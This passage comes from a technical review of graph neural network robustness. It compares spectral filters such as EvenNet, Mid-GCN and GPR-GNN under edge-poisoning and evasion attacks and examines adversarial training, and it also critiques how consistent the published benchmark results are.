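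| h in training | h in testing | MLP | GCN | FAGCN | GPR-GNN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 57.9% | 75.2% | 81.3% | 95.9% | 95.3% |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 57.2% | 60.3% | 60.4% | 53.5% | 94.6% |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 56.9% | 60.5% | 85.8% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 59.2% | 77.9% | 57.3% | 66.5% | 96.3% |

GPR-GNN is slightly more accurate than EvenNet when the training and test graphs have the same pattern, but its accuracy drops almost to chance when it is trained at h = 0.92 and tested on a graph with the opposite pattern. A low-pass filter learned on the homophilic graph removes the high frequencies, which contain the label information in the test graph.

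The odd powers cause this drop. When Lei and colleagues kept them but added a training penalty on their weights, accuracy on the reversed graph rose from 53.5% to 93.9%. In a milder version of the test, where h went from 0.82 to 0.18, the penalised model scored 78.1%, between GPR-GNN's 56.2% and EvenNet's 82.6%.

These results show the mechanism under conditions that an attacker could rarely create. Lowering h from 0.92 to 0.08 would require replacing 84% of the edges, or inserting more than ten false edges for every real one. The attacks in earlier sections usually changed at most 25% of the edges.

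### One false edge in a two-step average

Suppose a node of class +1 has four neighbours, and every node within two steps of it is also of class +1. An attacker links it to a node of class −1 that has four neighbours, all of class −1. A plain average over direct neighbours then lowers the target's value from 1 to 0.6, as in the earlier example.

Suppose the filter takes a plain average over two-step walks. Walks through the four genuine neighbours still end at nodes whose values average 1. The false neighbour now has five neighbours, four of class −1 and the target itself, so walks through it end at nodes whose values average (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6. The target's value falls to (4 − 0.6)/5 = 0.68. Ignoring direct neighbours reduces the damage only from 0.40 to 0.32, because most of the false neighbour's own neighbours are also of class −1.

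The calculation gives the same 0.68 on a graph where every edge joins opposite classes and the attacker adds a same-class edge. An even filter is therefore equally vulnerable on both kinds of graph to an edge that breaks the existing pattern.

### EvenNet under attack

Lei and colleagues argue that poisoning causes a milder version of the problem seen in their synthetic test, because it leaves the training graph less homophilic than the test graph. They measured this gap on Cora after attacks that changed 20% of the edges.

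| Attack | One-hop homophily, training | One-hop homophily, test | One-hop gap | Two-hop homophily, training | Two-hop homophily, test | Two-hop gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| MinMax | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

The two-hop gap is less than half the one-hop gap under Metattack but only slightly smaller under MinMax. The formula for seven classes would give two-hop gaps of 0.27 and 0.36, so balance theory doesn't explain the small gap under Metattack. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* suggests that the gap is small because an attack can alter only a small fraction of the longer paths in a graph. But an attack can alter a larger fraction of the paths near a target, as the earlier example of false neighbours' own neighbours showed.

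The table shows accuracy after the same two attacks. ACM is a network of papers in three classes.

| Graph and attack | MLP | GCN | GPR-GNN | EvenNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Metattack | 58.6% | 63.8% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 62.9% | 62.0% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| ACM, Metattack | 85.7% | 68.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Cora, MinMax | 59.8% | 69.2% | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| Citeseer, MinMax | 63.7% | 68.0% | 72.8% | 73.5% |
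| ACM, MinMax | 85.7% | 69.4% | 88.2% | 89.8% |

EvenNet beats GPR-GNN in all six cases, but by only 0.7 to 1.6 points, about the spread between runs. GPR-GNN already beats the GCN by 5 to 21 points, so most of EvenNet's lead over the GCN comes from design choices it shares with GPR-GNN, such as learned weights and a separate term for the node itself. Both attacks used a GCN as their surrogate, and neither targeted even filters.

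On eight clean graphs, EvenNet was about one point less accurate than GPR-GNN on average. Restricting the filter to even powers therefore raises accuracy under poisoning by about as much as it lowers accuracy on clean graphs.

The restriction helped far more when homophily changed drastically after training. Lei and colleagues applied DICE to the ACM test graph as an evasion attack. With changes equal to 40% of the edges, EvenNet scored 89.2% and GPR-GNN 79.3%. At 120%, EvenNet scored 88.7%, while GPR-GNN fell to 63.4%. On some graphs, EvenNet's accuracy recovered as the attack grew, as one would expect once cross-class edges dominate.

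EvenNet had no advantage when edges were changed at random in both the training and test parts of the graph. With changes equal to 60% of Cora's edges, it scored 76.0% and GPR-GNN scored 76.7%. Such changes weaken homophily without reversing it. The two models' results were also close on heterophilic graphs after MinMax changed 20% of the edges. EvenNet scored 52.9% on Chameleon and 33.2% on Squirrel, while GPR-GNN scored 50.4% and 32.5%. The MLP was only two to four points behind on these graphs.

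### The filter behind Mid-GCN

Huang and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of Cora and Citeseer before and after Metattack and found that those in the middle of the spectrum changed least. They therefore designed a filter that peaks there, by applying the high-pass filter to the output of the low-pass one:

(I − Â)(I + Â) = I − Â²

Its response is λ(2 − λ), which is 0 at both ends of the spectrum and 1 in the middle. The right-hand side contains only even powers of Â. EvenNet's formula gives this filter when w₀ = 1, w₁ = −1 and the other weights are zero.

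EvenNet and the basic Mid-GCN filter share the symmetry g(λ) = g(2 − λ), but this symmetry doesn't determine which frequencies they keep. With positive weights, EvenNet suppresses the middle frequencies relative to the lowest and highest, which is why Lei and colleagues call it a band-reject filter. A negative weight on Â² can turn it into a mid-pass filter.

The simplest filter that keeps both ends of the spectrum is Â², and the simplest that keeps the middle is I − Â². Changing an edge changes their outputs by equal and opposite amounts, as it does for I + Â and I − Â. The size of the output change therefore can't show whether it is safer to keep the middle frequencies or the two ends.

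The two filters differ in how much class information they preserve. Suppose the classes have the values +1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, every node has four edges, h is 0.8 and there are no short loops. A quarter of two-step walks return to their starting node, so Â² gives that node a weight of 1/4 and each of the 12 nodes two steps away a weight of 1/16. For a node of class +1, the average value of those 12 nodes is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

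| Filter | Average output for class +1 | Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (no edges) | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| Â² | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.33 | 94% |
| I − Â² | 1 − 0.52 = 0.48 | 0.78 | 73% |

These figures ignore chance variation in how many of the 12 nodes agree. The mid-pass filter does worse than the MLP because it subtracts evidence that usually supports the right class. On a homophilic graph, a mid-pass filter would start with poor accuracy even if edge changes barely affected it.

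Huang and colleagues cite the condition g(0) = g(2) as evidence that their Mid-GCN filter generalises between homophilic and heterophilic graphs. But the filter, λ(2 − λ), is zero at both λ = 0 and λ = 2, so it performs equally on the two rings discussed earlier only because it erases the labels on both.

### A claim that two-step terms cancel false edges

Yan, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for I − Â² in *Convex-Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks*. They consider a false edge from a target u to a node v whose neighbours have nearly the same features as v. According to their proposition, the filter "exactly cancels" the interference from this edge as those neighbours become identical to v.

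Their proof does not show this. With the filter Â, a false edge between the target u and a node v adds x_v/√(d_u d_v) to the target's output. In the proof, the two-step walks through v add the same amount to Â²X, because v's neighbours resemble v. The filter I − Â² subtracts this amount but has no one-step term to offset it, so the false edge changes the output by as much as it does with Â, in the opposite direction.

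The filter Â − Â² would cancel the interference, since it subtracts one term from the other. But it would also remove the useful evidence from any genuine neighbour whose own neighbours resemble it, because the same calculation applies.

Yan and colleagues support the claim with an experiment on their full model, DCQ-GNN. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, a DICE attack on 10% of the edges lowered DCQ-GNN's accuracy from 85.5% to 77.6% and a GCN's from 82.0% to 60.6%. DCQ-GNN combines low-, mid-, high- and all-pass filters and chooses their weights for each node, so this result can't isolate the effect of I − Â². Yan and colleagues removed individual filters only on clean graphs, where removing the mid-pass filter raised accuracy from 90.9% to 91.2% on the homophilic Computers graph and lowered it from 52.3% to 49.6% on Squirrel.

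### Distances between linked nodes

Huang and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for Mid-GCN's robustness. One concerns the distance between the outputs of two linked nodes, u and v. As described earlier, they calculate that I + Â multiplies this distance by 1 − 1/√(d_u d_v) and I − Â multiplies it by 1 + 1/√(d_u d_v). For I − Â², they obtain

1 + (1/√(d_u d_v)) × Σ 1/d_t, summed over the common neighbours t of u and v

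If the nodes have no common neighbour, the factor is 1 and the distance stays the same. The sum is below 1 on average, so the distance depends less on the degrees of u and v than with the other two filters. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attack changes the distance least under the mid-pass filter.

Like the other two formulas, this one leaves out the nodes' other neighbours. On the ring of four nodes with the values (3, 1, 3, 1), linked nodes have no common neighbour, so by the formula their distance should stay at 2. In fact, I − Â² returns zero at every node, so the distance becomes 0.

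The theorem also represents an attack only as a change in the degrees of u and v. If both nodes have four edges and u gains a fifth, the weight of the existing edge between them, 1/√(d_u d_v), falls from 0.25 to 0.22. The theorem accounts for this weakening but not for the features that u receives through the new edge, which cause most of the harm in the examples above.

The measured differences are in the predicted direction. After Metattack had changed 25% of Cora's edges, the average distance between linked nodes with more than ten edges changed by 5.4% in a GCN and 2.7% in Mid-GCN. On Citeseer, the figures were 3.9% and 2.4%. However, such nodes are harder to influence than typical ones, and a stable average distance doesn't mean that nodes are still classified correctly.

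Huang and colleagues also report that the rank of A² is more stable under Metattack than the rank of A. But A is symmetric, so squaring it squares its eigenvalues and leaves the same number non-zero. The two matrices therefore have equal rank, and any measured difference must come from rounding or from how the software estimates rank.

### Average shifts and chosen edges

Mid-GCN's other theoretical support is a theorem about the eigenvalues μ of Â. The theorem divides them into a low-frequency band near 1, a middle band around 0 and a high-frequency band near −1, and states that the expected shift caused by changing one edge is smallest in the middle band.

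The proof averages over the edges already in the graph, so it describes the deletion of a random edge, whereas attackers mostly insert edges of their choosing. The theorem also averages the shifts before comparing their size, so increases and decreases can cancel. By the first-order formula in the previous section, adding an edge between u and v shifts an eigenvalue at μ = 0 by 2x_u x_v. This is positive for some pairs and negative for others, and an attacker can pick a pair for which it is large.

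The ring of four nodes gives an example. Adding a chord between nodes 1 and 3 changes the eigenvalues of Â as follows.

| Signal before the attack | μ before | μ after | Shift | Response of I − Â² before | Response after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 0.89 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −1 | −2/3 | +1/3 | 0 | 0.56 |

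One middle frequency moves exactly as far as the highest frequency, because the chord joins the two nodes where the signal (1, 0, −1, 0) has opposite values. The other middle frequency doesn't move, because its signal is zero at both nodes. On the two triangles from the previous section, the eigenvalue closest to the middle moved further than the most negative one.

The table also suggests a better argument for Mid-GCN. The response λ(2 − λ) is flat at its peak, so a shift of 1/3 from there lowers it by only 0.11, while the same shift from an end of the spectrum raises it by 0.56. So a filter can be stable for middle-frequency signals even if their frequencies shift. But Â² is equally flat in the middle, and both filters are steep at the ends, where the labels lie in strongly homophilic and strongly heterophilic two-class graphs.

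Metattack moved Cora's middle eigenvalues least, which is compatible with all this because even randomly inserted edges move the two ends of the spectrum more, on average, than the middle. This result doesn't show what an attacker could do by targeting the middle frequencies.

### Mid-GCN's results and its tuned filters

Mid-GCN did well in its tests. The table shows accuracy on Cora under Metattack. Pro-GNN is a defence that learns a cleaned version of the graph while training the classifier.

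| Edges changed | GCN | GPR-GNN | Pro-GNN | Mid-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 85.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 59.6% | 61.8% | 73.3% | 76.6% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 57.2% | 69.7% | 72.9% |

With a 25% attack budget, Mid-GCN leads the GCN by 25 points and Pro-GNN by three, without repairing the graph. On Citeseer at the same budget, its lead over Pro-GNN is only 0.2 points. Mid-GCN's 76.6% on Cora at a 20% budget is not directly comparable with EvenNet's 77.7%, because the two papers' figures for GPR-GNN under the same attack differ by 14 points.

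The models in these tests did not use the symmetric filter I − Â². Huang and colleagues replaced it with a more general one,

(bI − Â)(I + Â) = bI + (b − 1)Â − Â²

and tuned b for each dataset. Only b = 1 gives an even filter. The response is (b − 1 + λ)(2 − λ).

| b | Used for | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cora-ML, Polblogs | −1.6 | −0.45 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 |
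| 0.5 | Cora | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | None of the six datasets | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | Film | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |

The filters for Citeseer and Github used b = 0.55, which gives nearly the same response as Cora's. The minus signs at low frequencies matter little on their own, because the learned weight matrix can reverse the sign of the whole output. The tuned filter passes the smoothest signal twice as strongly as the middle frequency on Cora, and eight times as strongly on Cora-ML and Polblogs, a network of political blogs. The filter for Film, a network of actors, is close to an ordinary low-pass filter.

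Huang and colleagues also varied b on Cora and Citeseer after Metattack had changed 10% of the edges. Accuracy stayed stable for b from 0 to 0.7, which they took as evidence that middle and high frequencies are crucial to the defence. But at b = 0 the filter is −(Â + Â²), whose response is −2 at λ = 0 and zero at the middle frequency, λ = 1. A filter that removes the middle frequency therefore did about as well as the one they chose. The two-step term −Â² is present at every value of b, so averaging over two steps more plausibly explains Mid-GCN's robustness than its response to middle frequencies does.

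## Learned filters with and without adversarial training

GPR-GNN and FAGCN can learn a low-pass filter, a high-pass filter or something in between, so in principle they could learn whichever filter best withstands false edges. Ordinary training does little to steer them towards such a filter, because it rewards only accuracy on the labelled nodes of the given graph. Adversarial training, which attacks the model while it learns, has made GPR-GNN considerably more robust.

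### What ordinary training rewards

Training adjusts GPR-GNN's weights γ_k to lower the loss on the training nodes. Chien and colleagues explain that the model avoids oversmoothing this way, because if averaging over many steps raises the training loss, the weights on those steps shrink. An evasion attack adds false edges after training, so they never raise the training loss and the weights cannot adapt to them.

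In a poisoning attack, the weights do adapt to the false edges. In the earlier one-node calculation, a node has four agreeing neighbours and k false ones. The best output, up to scale, is

own value + (4 − k) × mean of the neighbours' values

The model learns a weight of 4 for the neighbours' mean when the training nodes have no false edges, 2 when they have two, and −2 when they have six. With the negative weight, the model subtracts the neighbours' mean, as a high-pass filter does. On nodes that the attacker left alone, the weight fitted to two false edges gives an accuracy of 98.3%, barely below the best possible 98.7%. The weight fitted to six gives 24%, because the model then treats agreeing neighbours as evidence for the wrong class.

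Mild poisoning therefore makes a learned filter smooth slightly too little, while poisoning that reverses the homophily pattern makes the filter harmful. Metattack's poisoning of Cora appears to be mild, since Lei and colleagues found that homophily was still three times the random level even in the training part. They also found that models with learned filters were generally more robust to poisoning than a GCN and similar models.

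Learned filters also did well against DICE, which picks its edges at random. When Yan and colleagues used DICE to change 20% of Pubmed's edges, the GCN lost 24% of its accuracy. BernNet and JacobiConv, which both learn polynomial filters, lost about 8%, and Yan and colleagues' own model, DCQ-GNN, lost 4.5%. DCQ-GNN's accuracy after the attack was 85.6%, about what an MLP scores on Pubmed.

### GPR-GNN and FAGCN under Nettack

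The advantage almost disappeared when Nettack selected the edges. The table shows accuracy on the target nodes in Zhu and colleagues' poisoning tests.

| Graph | GCN | GPR-GNN | FAGCN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 18.3% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 64.4% |
| Citeseer | 20.6% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 70.6% |
| FB100 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 6.1% | 57.8% |
| Snap Patents | 2.2% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 30.0% |

GPR-GNN and FAGCN beat the GCN by two to eight points but trail the MLP by 22 to 55 points. Both have a separate term for the node's own features, so they could have learned to ignore the edges. On FB100, this would have barely lowered clean accuracy, because GPR-GNN scored 56.7% on the clean targets, about the same as the MLP. But relying on uninformative edges also does little harm to accuracy until someone attacks them, so ordinary training does not reliably teach a model to ignore them.

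As with GraphSAGE, the few nodes under attack have little influence on the weights that GPR-GNN applies to every node. FAGCN could subtract a false neighbour individually, but it had not learned to do so even on clean Cora.

The results under Metattack were less uniform. On Cora, GPR-GNN scored 48.3% and FAGCN 60.1%, against 32.0% for the GCN. On Citeseer, GPR-GNN scored 35.3%, 14 points below the GCN. Using the same attack and budget on Cora, Lei and colleagues reported a GPR-GNN score 28 points higher than the 48.3% here, so the model's apparent robustness depends heavily on the experimental set-up.

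GPR-GNN looks more robust when judged by certificates. On Cora, its certificates cover an average of 0.63 added edges, more than H2GCN's, although H2GCN beat it by 17 points under Nettack.

### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training changes what the model is rewarded for. In the notation used earlier for attacks, it solves

minimise over θ: the maximum of loss(θ, A′) over all A′ within the budget

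The inner maximum corresponds to the worst graph the attacker could produce, and the outer minimum to the weights that do best against that worst case. The aim is to withstand evasion attacks. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) solve this min-max problem approximately. They train on the clean graph for the first ten rounds. In each later round, they run 20 steps of an attack on the current model, then update its weights on the attacked graph.

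A GCN or APPNP model has a fixed filter, so it can respond to adversarial training only by changing how it processes features. Gosch and colleagues therefore used two models with learned filters, GPR-GNN with ten steps of averaging and ChebNetII, which builds its filter from Chebyshev polynomials of Â instead of plain powers. Both can approximate a wide range of filter responses, so training can in principle select a robust one.

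### Perfect robustness by memorising the graph

Earlier studies of adversarial training on graphs used the transductive setting, in which the test nodes and their clean edges are available during training. Gosch and colleagues point out that this makes the problem trivial. A defence can store the clean graph and substitute it for any later graph, so its accuracy under attack equals its clean accuracy. If the underlying model has the lowest possible clean error, this defence is an optimal solution to the min-max problem. It would be useless in practice because it would also ignore genuine new edges.

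Self-training can give trained models a similar shortcut. A first model learns from the labelled nodes and predicts labels for the others, and a second model then trains on all the nodes. In the transductive setting, these predicted labels, or pseudo-labels, include those of the test nodes and come from the clean graph. When Gosch and colleagues separated the effects of self-training and adversarial training on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the GCN's gain in robustness. Adversarial training alone could even make the GCN less robust.

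GPR-GNN learned the shortcut almost completely. Gosch and colleagues trained it with pseudo-labels against an attacker allowed as many changes as the graph had edges. It scored 82.0% on clean Cora and between 80.6% and 81.7% after four different attacks of that size. The model had learned not to use the edges, like an MLP, and memorised which pseudo-label belonged to which features. An MLP trained only on 20 true labels per class scored 55.1% on Cora in Kipf and Welling's comparison, so most of GPR-GNN's accuracy probably came from information about the clean graph contained in the pseudo-labels.

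Gosch and colleagues therefore switched to an inductive setting, which hides the validation and test nodes during training and adds them to the graph only for evaluation. Memorising the training graph then doesn't help a model classify the new nodes, and self-training can't leak their labels. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, with over 453,000 experiments, still uses the transductive setting, so a defence that stored the clean graph would score perfectly in its evasion tests.

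### A limit on changes at each node

The attacker used in training also needs realistic limits. A budget for the whole graph lets an attacker replace most of the neighbours of many nodes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with such a budget, many of the misclassified nodes had received more false edges than they had real ones. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* argued that changes of that size may alter a node's true class. A model trained on them learns to keep its prediction when it should change it.

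Their attack, LR-BCD (locally constrained randomised block coordinate descent), adds a limit for each node. It extends PR-BCD, an attack that has only the overall budget. Both repeat the following steps:

1. Pick a random subset of node pairs and give each possible edge change a value between 0 and 1.
2. Adjust these values by a gradient step that increases the model's loss.
3. Reduce the values until they fit the budget.

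In the third step, LR-BCD goes through the changes from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each one only as far as the overall budget and the limits of both nodes allow. A node's limit is usually half its degree, rounded down, so a node with one edge can have no changes, and a node with two or three edges can have only one. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so LR-BCD is much more restricted than Nettack with a budget equal to the target's degree.

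The limit should also affect the learned filter. In the one-node calculation, LR-BCD could add at most two false edges, which leaves the best self-weight at 0.33. PR-BCD could add four, which raises it to 1, so training against PR-BCD should favor a filter that ignores the edges.

### Accuracy after adversarial training

The table shows each model's accuracy on Cora-ML after a direct LR-BCD attack with a budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges. GAT stands for graph attention network.

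| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 48.5% | 55.8% | 59.4% |
| GAT | 27.1% | 31.5% | 59.2% |
| APPNP | 55.5% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| ChebNetII | 55.5% | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| GPR-GNN | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |

Under attack, GPR-GNN lost 26.5 points with ordinary training, about 19 with self-training alone, and 8.9 with adversarial training added, so adversarial training by itself roughly halved the drop. Gosch and colleagues describe the result as a fourfold gain in robustness over standard training. An ordinary GCN lost 34.0 points, 3.8 times as many as the adversarially trained GPR-GNN, but the two differ in model, labels and training method.

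A flexible filter alone was not enough for robustness. ChebNetII can represent much the same range of filters as GPR-GNN, but it scored 11 points lower, only slightly above APPNP, which has a fixed filter. On Cora, ChebNetII adversarially trained with LR-BCD reached 57.9% accuracy under attack, below APPNP's 62.6%. Robustness evidently also depends on the polynomials used to build the filter, or on how easily training can adjust them.

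GPR-GNN improved on the other graphs as well. The next table uses the same attack and budget. "Adversarial" again includes self-training, except on graphs where the training labels make it unnecessary.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPR-GNN ordinary, clean | GPR-GNN ordinary, attacked | GPR-GNN adversarial, clean | GPR-GNN adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 45.3% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
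| Pubmed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 78.8% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% | 35.4% | 72.8% | 49.7% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 15.8% | 40.0% | 28.4% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Adversarial training hardly reduced accuracy on clean graphs, except on Squirrel. These results use the version of Squirrel without duplicates, on which Platonov and colleagues measured 36.6% accuracy for a network that ignores the edges. The adversarially trained GPR-GNN is about as accurate as that network on the clean graph and less accurate under attack.

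The same question arises for the citation graphs, because the accuracy tables do not include an MLP trained on the same pseudo-labels. In Lei and colleagues' tests, MLPs that had true labels for 60% of the nodes scored about 75% on both Cora and Citeseer, above the adversarially trained GPR-GNN's 70% under attack. An MLP trained on pseudo-labels would probably score lower because they contain errors, but it might still match GPR-GNN under attack.

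The gain was much smaller on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 170,000 nodes. All its training nodes have true labels, so self-training was not used. Under an LR-BCD attack with a 10% budget, adversarial training raised GPR-GNN's accuracy only from 52.3% to 53.5%, while APPNP reached 54.0%. Under PR-BCD with the same budget, adversarial training lowered GPR-GNN's accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4% or less. Gosch and colleagues suggest that the graph's different structure explains these results, since changing even 1% or 2% of its edges reduces accuracy considerably.

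### What the trained filters look like

On Citeseer, GPR-GNN learned a low-pass filter in ordinary training. Adversarial training with LR-BCD kept the low-pass shape but let through more of the other frequencies. Adversarial training with PR-BCD, which does not limit edge changes per node, produced a high-pass filter instead. The same reversal occurred on Cora and Cora-ML.

After training with PR-BCD, only the weights on even powers were large, mainly γ₀ and γ₂ and to a lesser extent γ₄. Gosch and colleagues interpreted this as the model relying on the node's own features, since a two-step walk can return to its starting point. The weights also resembled those that Chien and colleagues found on graphs whose edges carry no information. On Karate Club, a small friendship network, the filter trained without local limits almost ignored the edges, while the one trained with them still used the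 graph. The reversal is therefore not evidence that emphasising differences between neighbours makes a model robust.

A filter with odd weights near zero can be high-pass in a fairly weak sense. For example, weights of 0.7 on the node's own scores and −0.3 on Âₛ² give a response of 0.4 at frequency 0, 0.7 at frequency 1 and about 0.63 at Cora's maximum of 1.5. This filter passes every frequency, though it weakens the lowest ones. It resembles the basic Mid-GCN filter, I − Â², but gives proportionally more weight to the node's own scores.

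Under each attack, the filter trained with that attack did best. On Citeseer at a 25% budget, the model trained with LR-BCD scored 70.1% against LR-BCD, while the model trained with PR-BCD scored 68.5%. Against PR-BCD, they scored 60.9% and 64.3% respectively. The choice of attacker in training therefore determines how far the model relies on the graph. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge having no general rule for setting the limits.

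Their certificates favour models that make little use of edges. The random copies of the graph keep only 40% of the edges and add each missing edge with a probability of 1%. On a graph of Citeseer's size, this gives each node about 20 random neighbours and leaves it fewer than two real ones. With three edge additions allowed, the certificates covered correct predictions for 1.7% of nodes with an ordinary GCN, 69.1% with GPR-GNN trained on LR-BCD, and 70.7% with GPR-GNN trained on PR-BCD.

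### Later work on flexible models and adversarial training

Graph transformers are even more flexible than learned filters, because they let each node use information from every other node and learn how much weight to give it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) trained a GCN and a transformer called Graphormer to recognise fake news from the pattern of retweets. The attacker injected extra users. Graphormer was among the least robust models after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was far more robust than the GCN, which gained little. This supports the view that flexible models benefit more from adversarial training, although the task was to classify whole graphs and the two models differ in many other ways.

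Other researchers have moved the defence out of the classifier. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, split the adversarial training loss into two parts:

s × loss on unaffected nodes + (1 − s) × worst-case loss on affected nodes

Here s is the share of nodes with no changed edge within the model's reach. They argue that the two parts favor different weights, so designers must train with small attack budgets, which leaves the model vulnerable to larger attacks. The split is less informative for GPR-GNN, because ten steps of averaging reach almost every node in many graphs, which makes s close to zero.

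Their alternative, GPR-GAE, repairs the graph before an ordinary classifier uses it. It learns to reconstruct a clean graph from randomly altered copies. Lee and Park use several learned GPR filters with different reaches because fixed averaging would make falsely linked nodes look alike and so hide the false edge. One filter might suppress a node's own features and emphasise those two steps away. The repair proceeds in small steps, and they prove that it settles on a stable graph, though not necessarily the true one, if each pass brings nearby graphs closer together. They tested the method in the inductive setting and report better robustness than earlier defences.

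Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, instead train against changes to the hidden vectors in every layer, but do not examine learned filters. *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (2025) is closer to the approach of Gosch and colleagues. It trains one branch, which has a learned Chebyshev filter, against edge attacks and a second branch against feature attacks. A gate sets how much each node relies on each branch. A penalty pushes the Chebyshev filter towards a low-pass response, which GPR-GNN also kept when each node had a limit on changes. On a strongly heterophilic graph with two classes, however, a low-pass filter would suppress the frequencies that carry the labels.

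## What attack tests show and how far they can be trusted

Published results for the same named attack depend heavily on details such as how the victim model was trained and which model the attacker used to choose the edges. These details can change which filter looks more robust.

### One attack, three sets of results

Three papers report accuracy on Cora after Metattack changed 20% of the edges. Zhu and colleagues tested models that keep a node's own features separate from its neighbors' features, Lei and colleagues tested EvenNet, and Huang and colleagues tested Mid-GCN.

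| Model | Zhu and colleagues | Lei and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 32.0% | 63.8% | 59.6% |
| GPR-GNN | 48.3% | 76.3% | 61.8% |
| Pro-GNN | 45.1% | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| FAGCN | 60.1% | 72.1% | – |
| GNNGuard | 74.2% | 76.0% | – |
| MLP | 64.6% | 58.6% | – |

The GCN's results span 32 points, more than the margins by which EvenNet (14 points) and Mid-GCN (17 points) beat the GCN in their own papers. The practical advice also depends on which column is used. On the first column's figures, a user facing this attack would do better to drop the GCN and ignore the edges. On the second column's figures, the GCN beats the MLP by five points and GPR-GNN beats it by 18.

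The choice of attack, the data split and the GCN's clean accuracy do not explain the difference in results. Zhu and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both used Meta-Self, the version of Metattack that uses a surrogate model's predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes. Both trained on 10% of the nodes, validated on 10% and tested on 80%. The GCN's accuracy before the attack was also similar, at 83.1% in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 83.5% in Huang and colleagues'.

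The MLP's scores differ by six points between the studies. An MLP doesn't use the edges, so this difference must come from the labels or the training. But the MLP did better in the study where the GCN did much worse, so easier training data can't explain the gap between the GCN's scores.

Tuning probably explains part of the difference for GPR-GNN. Lei and colleagues gave it ten steps of averaging and tried four starting values, from 0.1 to 0.9, for the weight on a node's own scores. At 0.9 the filter starts out close to an MLP. Zhu and colleagues gave every model two layers and 64 hidden units. But the GCN had two layers and 64 units in both studies, and its results differ even more between them.

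The remaining possible causes are the poisoned graphs and the details of training on them. Every GNN that both papers tested did worse in Zhu and colleagues' study, most by 12 to 32 points, which is consistent with that study's false edges being more damaging. GNNGuard, which removes or weakens edges between dissimilar nodes, lost less than two points. No experiment has isolated the cause, but running both sets of trained models on both sets of poisoned graphs would help.

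Training details could matter a lot because Metattack harms models through training. When Zhu and colleagues used it as an evasion attack, most models lost less than two points. Early stopping or a different dropout rate would barely affect a clean GCN but might change how much a poisoned one learns from the false edges.

The comparison between filters is no more stable than the scores. On Cora, GPR-GNN leads the GCN by 16, 13 or 2 points, depending on the paper. On Citeseer, it is 14 points behind the GCN in Zhu and colleagues' results but 8 points ahead in Lei and colleagues'.

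### Edges chosen to hurt a different model

An attacker who uses a surrogate model to choose edges finds the ones that harm that model. If the victim model uses a different filter, the same edges may do little harm or even help it. Attack results from a surrogate can therefore be misleading, for example when the target node has a mixed neighbourhood.

Suppose a node of class +1 has two neighbours of its own class and two of class −1. The neighbours' mean is 0, so the low-pass output (1 + mean) and the high-pass output (1 − mean) are both 1. An attacker can add one edge.

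| Edge added | Mean | Low-pass output | High-pass output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| To the other class, chosen to hurt the low-pass filter | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| To the same class, chosen to hurt the high-pass filter | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The high-pass model's apparent robustness comes entirely from the choice of surrogate. The model gets better under attack when the attacker uses a low-pass surrogate, but when the attacker targets each filter directly, both lose exactly 0.2.

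Nettack and Metattack both use averaging surrogates, so most results for high-pass, mid-pass and even filters carry this risk. The size of the bias is hard to predict because real models also learn weights and combine several filters.

Ngo and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch in their 2026 benchmark, where they ran PR-BCD with a GCN as its surrogate. The attack was very effective against GCN victims on Cora and Citeseer and beat Nettack in most settings. But against GraphSAGE and two other architectures, it no longer beat FGA, a simpler attack that follows the surrogate's gradient.

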